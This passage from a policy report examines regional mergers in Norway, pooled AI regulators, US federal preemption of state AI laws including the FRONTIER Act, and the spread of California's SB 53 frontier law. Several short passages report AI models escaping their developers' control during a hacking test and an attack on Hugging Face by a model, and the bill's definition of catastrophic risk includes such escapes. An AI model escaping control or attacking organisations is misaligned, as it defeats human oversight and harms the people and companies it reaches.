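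Changes in attitudes may matter more than turnout. The same earlier research found that people in merged municipalities felt less able to influence politics, trusted their representatives less, were less satisfied with local democracy and felt less attached to their community. Tavares notes that several researchers see a trade-off between efficiency and democracy. If a merger saves nothing overall, residents lose some influence without any gain in efficiency.

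### How Norway merged its counties and split them again

Norway has two levels of local government. Municipalities run primary schools and care for the elderly, while counties run upper secondary schools, regional roads and public transport. In June 2017 the national authorities settled on a map that merged many municipalities and counties. By January 2020 Norway had 356 municipalities instead of 428, and its 19 counties had become 11. Some counties merged willingly, but the national government forced others to merge despite loud opposition.

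The strongest resistance came from Finnmark, in the far north, which had to merge with its more populous neighbour, Troms. In May 2018 Finnmark held a referendum in which 87% voted against the merger. The vote was not binding, and the government went ahead.

In *A short lived union* (Regional Studies Association, 2026), the political geographer Kristin Smette Gulbrandsen traces the resistance to the region's history. Finnmark is part of the homeland of the Sámi, an indigenous people. From about 1850 the Norwegian state tried to assimilate them and restricted the use of their language. In the late 1970s a plan for a hydropower scheme in a core Sámi area led to a bitter conflict. Afterwards Norway set up a Sámi parliament and later transferred most of Finnmark's land to a regional body. Opponents of the merger presented it as one more case of the state imposing its will on the north. The state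 had made such a merger before, enlarging the district in 1787 and breaking it up again in 1866.

The Norwegian government had justified larger counties mainly by efficiency. It played down regional identity, partly because Norwegians take less interest in county politics than in municipal politics. Gulbrandsen considers this a serious mistake, because people can be strongly attached to a region without caring much about its council elections. She also thinks the efficiency argument was inconsistent, since the reform left out Oslo, the capital.

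History does not explain all of the opposition. Viken, formed by merging three counties around Oslo, had no comparable past, yet it was almost as unpopular with the politicians who had to run it. During preparations for the merger, most officials in the three counties wanted to abandon it, according to the news site NewsinEnglish.no. The reform survived because the Christian Democrats, a small party whose votes the government needed in parliament, continued to support it.

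Voters got their first chance to respond to the mergers on 9 September 2019, when they elected both the new municipal councils and the new county councils. Strebel and Schakel used survey answers and election results to see whether the mergers affected the vote. People who opposed a merger and thought the issue important were more likely to choose a party that campaigned against mergers, especially in the county election. Those parties also gained in counties that the national government had forced to merge. In the municipal elections, the researchers found no link between contested mergers and the parties' results.

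One explanation for the difference is that voters thought less was at stake in the county election. Most Norwegians regard municipal elections as more important, so they consider schools and care homes when they vote for a municipal council. They had less to lose in the county election and could use it to protest. Low interest in county politics had made the mergers look safe, but on this explanation it also made a protest vote more likely.

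After the 2021 election, the Labour Party formed a government with the Centre Party, which had campaigned hard against the mergers. In June 2022 parliament voted to dissolve three of the merged counties: Viken, Troms and Finnmark, and Vestfold and Telemark. Their seven former counties returned on 1 January 2024, bringing the total to 15. Four other mergers survived.

Norway paid for this reorganisation twice, because the three merged counties had to combine their staff, contracts and computer systems and then separate them four years later. If, for illustration, merging a county cost 200 million kroner and splitting it cost another 200 million, the merged county would have had to save 100 million a year from its first day to break even. It would have had to do this while spending its last year and a half preparing to close. Gulbrandsen concludes that a reform carried out only for efficiency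 can turn into "a source of bureaucratic waste".

### Why the other Norwegian reforms lasted

The new government also wanted to undo mergers of municipalities, police districts and courts. Christensen and Laegreid (2025), in *Reversing Government Reforms*, followed all four attempts from 2021 to 2024 and found that only the county reform could be reversed to any great extent, while the other three attempts mostly ended in gradual adjustments. Norway had 357 municipalities in 2024, one more than in 2020, because Haram had separated from the town of Ålesund.

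Several things probably made the counties easier to split. They provide fewer services than municipalities, so there was less to divide. Their old borders and names were still familiar after only two years. Unlike police districts and courts, they also had elected councils in which opponents could organise. A majority in parliament was enough to split a county, whereas a small place that wants to leave a merged municipality may face a council in which its larger partner holds most of the seats.

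These explanations come from a few cases in one country, and they are not all consistent with each other. Familiar borders also existed in the municipalities, where people tend to be more attached to them. Timing may matter most. Each year that a merged body operates, it signs new contracts, moves more staff and closes more offices, which makes the old arrangement harder to restore. In veto player terms, the merger gradually becomes the status quo that its opponents have to overturn.

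Denmark's merged municipalities have lasted much longer. Most had chosen their partners, while Finnmark was merged with a partner it had rejected. This suggests a government can set a deadline and a minimum size without provoking a reversal if it leaves the people affected some real choices, although the two countries also differ in geography and party politics.

### Pooling AI regulators

No one has measured what governments save by pooling AI regulators. Studies of municipal services suggest that pooling scarce expertise would save more than pooling schools or roads. This is an inference, mainly from the finding that larger municipalities do better at specialised work. Testing an AI model is specialised work, more like a special police investigation than a routine patrol. In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, one merged municipality built up its digital capacity between 2017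 and 2022, but a single case cannot show how much the merger contributed.

A joint testing team is better judged by whether it can find faults that its members could not have found separately than by whether it lowers budgets. Most states employ few people who can test a frontier model, so they have little spending to cut, and a joint team would probably cost them more than they spend now. Sponsors who promise savings, as many sponsors of municipal mergers did, are likely to fail the third test even if the regulator works well.

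Free-riding could take a different form with AI. States seldom need to build anything to regulate software, but a state about to hand over its AI office could first sign a long contract with a favoured supplier or promote its staff, and leave the other members to pay. Denmark restricted such commitments before the merger. Another option is to make each state keep paying for any commitments it made after the talks began.

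A pooled AI regulator should provoke less anger than the merger of Troms and Finnmark did, but smaller states could still feel outvoted, and a change of government could lead one of them to withdraw. When Finnmark became a separate county again, it regained its familiar name and border, and its schools and roads were still in place. A state that left a joint AI regulator would regain its legal powers but would have to find its own experts again, and the difficulty of recruiting them was a large part of why it joined.

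## Moving the rules to the national level: the United States

Congress can remove much of the mismatch between a state's territory and an AI service's reach by passing one law for the whole country and barring states from enforcing their own. Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have pursued this since May 2025, and a few Democrats joined them in 2026, but no such law has passed.

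### How a federal law displaces state laws

The US Constitution puts federal law above state law. When a federal statute states which state laws it displaces, lawyers call this express preemption. Without such a provision, courts may still find that a federal statute displaces a state law, either because a company cannot obey both or because the federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state ones. But this requires a relevant federal statute, and Congress has passed few about AI, so the dispute has centred on express preemption.

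Suppose Congress required a yearly audit of every frontier model. California could still demand two a year if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. With a ceiling, a savings clause could list the state laws that stay in force, such as those on children's use of chatbots. A bill can also bar state laws for a fixed period, with or without a federal rule to replace them. This is usually called a moratorium.

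Small differences in wording can change how much state law a bill displaces. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) compares the phrases that Congress has used. A ban on state laws "relating to" AI would cover any state law connected to AI, while a ban on those that "expressly regulate" AI development would probably cover only laws that name AI development. A June 2026 draft used "specifically regulating", which falls somewhere in between and appears in no existing preemption law.

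Courts also judge a state law by its effect rather than by how the state describes it. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to do. Bullock expects that, by the same reasoning, a state could not save a rule about training AI models by presenting it as a rule about using them.

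Even a savings clause may preserve less than it seems. The Senate Commerce Committee published a critique of the 2025 moratorium which concluded that its savings clause saved nothing and was "just drafted to appear as though it does". Bullock, by contrast, reads the moratorium as sparing laws that apply to everyone and do not single out AI. This disagreement matters a great deal to the states because the attorneys general suing OpenAI rely on general consumer protection laws.

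### What Congress offered in earlier cases

When Congress overrode state rules on earlier technologies, it usually replaced them with federal rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that Congress rarely took over a whole subject, and that the major laws tended to have bipartisan support.

| Subject | What prompted Congress | What Congress did | What the states kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air travel | Fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft | Took control of the airspace in 1958; barred state rules on fares and routes in 1978 | No say over airspace, fares or routes |
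| Car emissions | California's limits in the early 1960s, then plans in other states | Authorised national limits in 1965; overrode state ones in 1967 | California alone could seek permission to set its own |
| Food labels | A rush of state bills in the late 1980s | Set strict national rules in 1990 | The power to enforce the national rules |
| Genetically modified food | Vermont's 2014 labelling law | Set a much weaker national standard in 2016 | No labelling rules of their own |

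The car makers did not want national rules at first. They opposed California's limits, then argued that the state's smog was a special case and that other states did not need to copy its limits. They asked Congress to step in only when New York and Pennsylvania began considering limits. Congress responded faster to Vermont's law, replacing it less than a month after it took effect, though two years after Vermont enacted it. By then, about half the states had similar bills or ballot measures pending, and Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect once enough other states passed similar ones.

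Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress is most likely to act when an industry fears many state rules more than a single federal rule, and supporters of regulation are willing to settle for the federal rule. The best time for federal action seems to be after state laws have begun to conflict but before they are well established.

The 1978 airline law is a partial exception, because Congress barred state rules on fares and routes while also cutting back federal ones. Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws could cite it as a precedent, although Congress had decades of experience with the rules it removed and kept federal safety rules for aircraft in force.

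Congress eventually acted in all of these cases, so they make federal action look more likely than it is. Privacy is a counterexample. By September 2025, when Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote, about twenty states had general privacy laws, but Congress had debated national bills for years without passing one.

### The moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years and put almost nothing in their place. More than 30 California legislators from both parties objected in a letter to House leaders, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025).

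The sponsors chose a budget bill because it could pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. But each of its provisions had to affect federal spending or revenue, so senators tied the moratorium to a broadband grant programme. A state that enforced its AI laws would risk losing grant money. A revised text was supposed to cover only a $500 million addition to the programme, but the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, argued that it probably put the full $42.5 billion at risk.

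Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, then co-sponsored a compromise that cut the moratorium from ten years to five. She soon turned against the compromise, arguing that Congress should first pass national laws on children's safety and privacy. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

The vote count makes opposition to the moratorium look larger than it was, because Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the push for it in the Senate, voted with the majority once it was clearly lost. But Democrats did not have the votes to block a budget bill by themselves, so Republicans decided the outcome. State attorneys general and consumer groups had also campaigned against the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

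The moratorium might also have been vulnerable to a legal challenge. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to a Supreme Court ruling that Congress may forbid states to legislate in a field only if it also sets up a federal scheme that regulates private companies or people there.

In September 2025 Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), which proposed another temporary moratorium. Two months later, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to the Center for American Progress. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a measure inside it has a good chance of becoming law. Unlike the budget bill, it needed 60 votes in the Senate, so it could not pass without Democratic support. Members of both parties objected to the idea, and the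 leaders dropped it in early December.

### What the president tried instead

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which relied on powers he already had. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose part of their broadband money, the same threat the Senate had considered in June.

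The order could not override state laws by itself. A president can direct federal agencies, but only Congress or a valid federal regulation can displace a state statute. The task force therefore had to persuade judges. One argument suggested in the order was that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between the states. A 2023 Supreme Court decision makes that argument hard to win. The court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farmers were in other states. California had lost the slaughterhouse case because Congress had passed a law with a preemption clause, but no such law protected the farmers in 2023.

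The order also called for a proposal to Congress, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national AI law. The order had also called on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make companies alter truthful AI outputs, and in July the commission proposed a policy statement. A state can take such a statement as a warning that a lawsuit may be coming, but courts do not have to accept the FTC's reading of the law.

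### Colorado replaces its law

Executive Order 14365 criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name. The act was the obvious target because it was the only state law to put extensive duties on AI developers across housing, employment, health care and education. It would have required developers to document their systems and guard against discrimination before anyone used them, whereas courts normally hold an employer or landlord liable after discrimination has happened.

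xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the act, and so did the Justice Department. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, known as SB 189, before any court had ruled on either challenge. Bullock describes the new requirements as less onerous and friendlier to business. The federal government thus got much of what it wanted from Colorado without winning a case or passing a law.

It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed, because Polis had wanted changes long before they were filed. He had reservations when he signed the original act, and in August 2025 he called a special session of the legislature to amend it. Legislators could not agree on amendments, but they postponed the act to 30 June 2026. All this happened before the executive order. The lawsuits, the approaching deadline, or both may have pushed the legislature into an agreement it had failed to reach the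 year before.

Other states had also been cautious for their own reasons. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and Texas narrowed one heavily before passing it. Other states were therefore not about to copy Colorado's law. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought Congress would have had a reason to act against Colorado, as it did against Vermont, if other states had been about to do so.

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI more and more six months after the president's December 2025 warning, which suggests that federal pressure had not worked well. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill that spring, weeks before a new federal draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that the strictest state frontier bills failed, while those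 close to companies' existing practice became law. Trump's pressure cannot fully explain this caution, because California's governor had already vetoed a strict bill in 2024.

Pressure therefore seems to have helped most where a state's leaders already had doubts. It did not produce a national rule, and it left the states free to legislate again.

### The June 2026 draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the ten-year moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, is 269 pages long and also covers jobs, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

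The draft would have imposed a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development included choosing what to train a model to do, training it and deciding before release whether it was safe enough. In return, developers of the largest models would have had to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. The draft also included $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

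The sponsors and their critics disagreed about how many state laws the draft would displace. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) gave two California examples: a law requiring summaries of training data, and part of another requiring watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video. Bullock expected courts to apply the draft much more broadly. He thought it would almost certainly displace Colorado's new law and a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also displace state rules on chatbots for children, because some companies could comply with those only by retraining their models.

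MacKenzie reports in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also warned that state protections for artists, civil rights and children were at stake. Bullock considered the federal part of the draft the best anyone had proposed, but thought the preemption made the whole worse than passing nothing. He suggested a fairer exchange, in which Congress would replace state laws on auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risks with federal versions.

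### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the sponsors moved close to that position by introducing a narrower bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925.

| | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws that fall | Those "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model | Those putting new duties on developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of it, and incident reports |
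| How long the bar lasts | Three years | No end date |
| State laws that survive | General laws; rules on activities after deployment | General laws; rules on using AI; protection of minors; rules on the state's own use of AI |
| Duties of developers | Risk plans, incident reports and outside audits | Similar duties, in three tiers by size |
| Federal regulator | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department |
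| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | Not included |

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must contribute in particular ways, such as by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Duties then increase with the size of the company:

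- Every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on each new frontier model it releases, and tell the under secretary about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year.
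- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a federally licensed organisation to assess its safety continuously. If that organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce.

Fines for breaking these rules can reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). State attorneys general can request companies' reports and sue under the federal rules, but under the bill's auditing section, a state must pause its case if the US attorney general sues over the same violations. This resembles the arrangement for food labels.

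California's law did not require OpenAI to report the models' escape during its hacking test. The bill probably would have, because it counts loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the sponsors, cited an escape that week as the kind of incident companies should disclose (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

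The narrower preemption won over at least one opponent of the June draft. The consumer group Public Knowledge called the new bill the best proposal so far, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Colorado's replacement law would seem to survive preemption because it does not deal with catastrophic risk, and California's rule on training data would too, as long as its purpose is not to reveal catastrophic risks.

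### Weak points in the bill

The preemption clause covers state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. A court could read "new" as exempting existing laws. The sponsors want the clause to cover those laws too, as their summary names the existing California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. Congress could prevent years of litigation by removing or defining "new".

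The bill also treats smaller models unevenly. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers only to frontier models, so states could arguably still demand disclosures about models below the computing threshold. But the clause on incident reports covers incidents involving any AI model. Developers of smaller models might therefore not have to report incidents to the federal government, and states could not require them to report either.

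This gap could grow, because the bill lets the under secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

Auditors also get unusual protection. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed auditor under state or federal law only for death or serious injury, and only if they could prove wilful misconduct. The argument for this is presumably that few firms would take on the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the protection makes federal licensing almost the only check on careless auditors.

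*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the bill, objects that it omits the June draft's whistleblower provisions, which the analysis calls the best part of that draft. Under the bill, an employee could report a danger to the under secretary but would have no new protection from being fired for it. Bullock thought the June provisions seriously defective because they protected only people who reported a violation of federal law, and an AI company can create a serious danger without violating federal law.

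### Emergency powers

The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary of commerce halt the development or use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order lasts at most 45 days. The company can ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by finding again that the danger exists. The company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, DC. It cannot challenge the first order until the secretary issues the final one, except on constitutional grounds.

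Companies may still prefer this to the present situation. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Anthropic could in practice comply only by withdrawing the model from everyone. Bullock argues that, whatever the danger, the government had to improvise with powers Congress designed for other purposes and gave the company no proper process.

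Under the FRONTIER Act, emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would gain some protection from sudden federal action as well as from state laws. An administration might avoid this limit by giving a different reason for restricting a model, such as foreign policy.

### For and against one national rule

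Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for preemption in 2025 by pointing to more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. In its executive order, the White House similarly argues that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones. But most bills never pass, and many of the laws that do pass require little of companies. In 2024, for instance, sixteen states set up bodies to study AI and fifteen funded research into it. The three state frontier laws are also so alike that a developer can largely satisfy them with the same documents. The existing burden is therefore a weak argument for preemption, and the estimates of its cost are also weak. The concern that later state laws will diverge is more reasonable.

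Frazier also argues that states should police the use of AI and leave its development to Congress, because a rule about training affects customers in every state. Olson's principle leads to a similar division. Fu and Phillips-Robins likewise suggest starting with a division between development and deployment. But the two are hard to separate, as in the case of children's chatbots. If a chatbot encourages self-harm and only retraining will stop it, a state cannot protect children without affecting development. The FRONTIER Act handles this problem better than the June draft, because it divides authority by type of risk and leaves laws protecting minors in place.

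Expertise is a stronger reason for national rules. Illinois requires audits of frontier developers, but the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete for work by being easy to satisfy. Preventing this takes detailed rules on licensing and conflicts of interest, and the federal government has far more capacity than Illinois to write and enforce them. One reply is that capacity doesn't help if officials don't want to use it, and Bullock notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical about AI safety. A single regulator can also be too strict. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn supporters of preemption that critics blame federal regulators of medicines and nuclear power for slowing innovation far more than safety requires.

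The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has long argued that federal technology laws should set minimum standards that states can exceed. The Center for American Progress also opposes broad preemption, and the California legislators who wrote to Congress called the moratorium a threat to public safety and state sovereignty. Congress's slowness strengthens their position. Parts of the June draft copied California's frontier law almost word for word, so even the federal proposal depended on a state acting first. A supporter of preemption could reply that state experimentation has now served its purpose and Congress should adopt the result.

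That reply assumes the result will stay adequate. Bullock expects AI's risks to grow and states to respond with stronger laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, which the June draft would have blocked. The FRONTIER Act blocks far fewer of these laws, but it blocks them permanently. An expiry date on its preemption clause would force Congress to revisit it, though this would leave developers with some uncertainty. National rules seem justified for catastrophic risks from frontier models, where expertise is scarce and harm can fall anywhere. The case is much weaker for hiring tools and other uses that state agencies already know well.

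### Prospects after the midterms

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune (the majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) have been working on a separate bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. As of mid-September, the senators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Thune and Cruz, both Republicans, will lose control of the Senate's agenda when Democrats take over in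 January.

In November 2026 Trahan proposed a federal floor, which would let states go further than the national rules. Many Democrats who rejected her June draft should find this easier to accept. But a floor removes much of the industry's reason to support a federal law, because a developer would have to follow the national rules and could still face stricter ones in California. Car makers, by comparison, accepted national limits partly because only one state could depart from them.

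A floor would also need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to stop the states from regulating AI. If the two sides cannot agree, state laws stay in force. That outcome suits supporters of state authority better than it suits developers, so developers have more reason to compromise. The Fable episode is another reason for them to compromise, because without a federal statute the administration can improvise again.

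## Following one state's law: copying and uniform acts

States can end up with similar AI rules even if Congress never passes a law. A company may apply one state's rule to all its customers because separate versions of its product would cost more, and other legislatures may then copy the statute. The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect" in the 1990s, after the state's strict limits on car emissions.

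### When a company follows one state's rule everywhere

A company that dislikes a state's rule can follow it for all its customers, make a separate version for that state, or stop serving the state. In this invented example, a chatbot company earns $50 million a year from a large state and $4 million from a small one. The figures below are the company's yearly costs in millions of dollars.

| Situation | One version everywhere | Separate version | Leaving the state | Cheapest choice |
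|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large state, cheap rule | 10 | 20 | 50 | One version everywhere |
| Large state, expensive rule | 30 | 20 | 50 | Separate version |
| Small state, cheap rule | 10 | 20 | 4 | Leave |

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who studied how EU rules spread to other countries, lists five conditions for this kind of influence. The market has to be large, and its government needs the capacity and the will to enforce strict rules. The rule also has to protect people who will not move elsewhere, such as consumers, and it has to be impractical for the company to sell different versions of its product in different markets.

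Companies do sometimes leave a state because of its laws. Sony does not sell its robot dog, Aibo, in Illinois, because the dog recognises faces and the state has a strict law on biometric data. In August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi when a state law required it to check everyone's age. A small state can reduce this risk by copying a rule that large states already enforce, since a company that already follows the rule has little to gain by leaving.

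Frontier AI rules are hard to confine to one state. A developer trains one model for everybody, and if California requires the developer to publish a safety plan on its website, people in Iowa can read it too. Rules about hiring tools are easier to confine, because an employer in Ohio can use the same software as one in New York City without paying for the audit the city requires.

Chatbots fall in between. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that a new California law could set a national standard. A company could offer the features it adds for that law only in California, but it would have to explain to parents elsewhere why their children do not get the same protection.

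### How California's text reached New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53, its frontier AI law, on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model, and report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from using their models internally.

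Three months earlier, New York's legislature had passed its own text, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It would also have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

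The amendment to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the original text with a close copy of California's law, including some of the introductory findings. New York dropped its strictest provision, the ban on risky releases, to match California.

Illinois copied from both states. Its bill, SB 315, combines California's definitions and most of its duties with New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents, higher fines and requirement that developers disclose their owners. All three texts specify that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, which three legislatures would be unlikely to come up with separately. SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill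 that aims to mitigate risks*).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Frontier model | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
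| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Statement of ownership | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

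A developer that operates in all three states will probably work to the 72-hour deadline. Suppose it learns enough at noon on 1 March 2027 to believe that a reportable incident has occurred. It must tell New York and Illinois by noon on 4 March, and it has little reason to wait until the 16th to tell California.

The audit is the largest difference. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but California dropped the requirement (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). TechNet, a technology industry group, objected in Illinois that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that an auditor would check only whether a company had followed its own plan, and that a company could follow a poor plan and still release a dangerous model.

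Illinois's other supposed additions are smaller. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as going beyond California's law by requiring an anonymous channel where employees can raise concerns. But California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already requires such a channel, with the same monthly updates for the employee who raised the concern.

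Copying also spread a gap in California's law, which did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. All three states define a "critical safety incident" in nearly the same words, so the other two laws probably would not have covered the attack either. Illinois's governor signed his state's version ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack.

### A national standard without a national law

Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, with about 20% of the population. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the states have in effect set a national standard. That description fits the safety plans, which developers publish for everyone.

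However, the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily before SB 53, according to the act's own findings. California mostly made an existing practice mandatory and extended it to companies that had been less forthcoming. The spread of SB 53 is therefore weak evidence that California could get developers everywhere to accept a rule they strongly disliked. The fines would not be much of a threat, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

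A state that relies on California's law also gets less than one that copies it. Iowa's attorney general, for example, can read a developer's safety plan but cannot sue under SB 53 if the developer ignores the plan, and Iowa does not receive the incident reports. The attorney general might still argue that a false promise in the plan deceived Iowa's consumers, but copying the statute would be a surer way to get enforcement power.

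OpenAI opposed California's first attempt at a frontier AI law but supported the Illinois bill. It calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws while Congress argues, and those laws eventually become the national standard. Nathan Calvin, who has followed the company's lobbying on SB 53, wrote on X that this "seems kinda like normal federalism to me", according to The Next Web. However, OpenAI's president helps to fund a campaign group that wants Congress to override state AI laws, according to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026).

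Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws let a state agency designate federal rules at least as strict as the state's, which a developer can then choose to follow instead. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reports. Illinois extends it to safety plans and audits, but accepts a federal standard only if that standard also requires outside audits. A federal reporting rule without audits could therefore replace state reporting in California and New York but not in Illinois.

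### The limit on regulating beyond a state's borders

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not unduly obstruct that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. This principle, called the dormant commerce clause, is the main constitutional objection to one state setting AI rules for the whole country.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the leading recent case, the farm groups failed to overturn California's pork ban. California consumes about 13% of the country's pork and imports nearly all of it. The farm groups argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected that general rule, because many ordinary state laws affect what people do in other states.

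The farm groups' other argument came closer, losing by five votes to four. It relied on a 1970 precedent that lets a court strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Five justices thought the groups had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but one of them, Amy Coney Barrett, thought judges had no way to weigh that burden against a moral objection to cruelty.

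Supporters of state AI laws can read the decision as settling most of the question. SB 53 treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco, and companies that sell in a state normally have to obey its laws. Publishing a safety plan also burdens a company with $500 million in revenue much less than building new barns burdens a pig farmer.

Opponents can point out that the court in *Ross* left open whether a state may directly regulate dealings that have no connection to it. SB 53 is not expressly limited to models built or offered in California, so read literally, it would cover a model that a Texas company trains and uses only in Texas. New York avoided this problem by limiting its act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A court could save California's act by reading a similar limit into it.

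The problem would be more serious if states regulated training itself. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Such a rule would have an obvious connection to California when applied to OpenAI, which is based there, but a developer elsewhere could argue that it had not yet offered anything to Californians. California could reply that a model can attack a Californian company before its release, as Hugging Face's experience in New York suggests.

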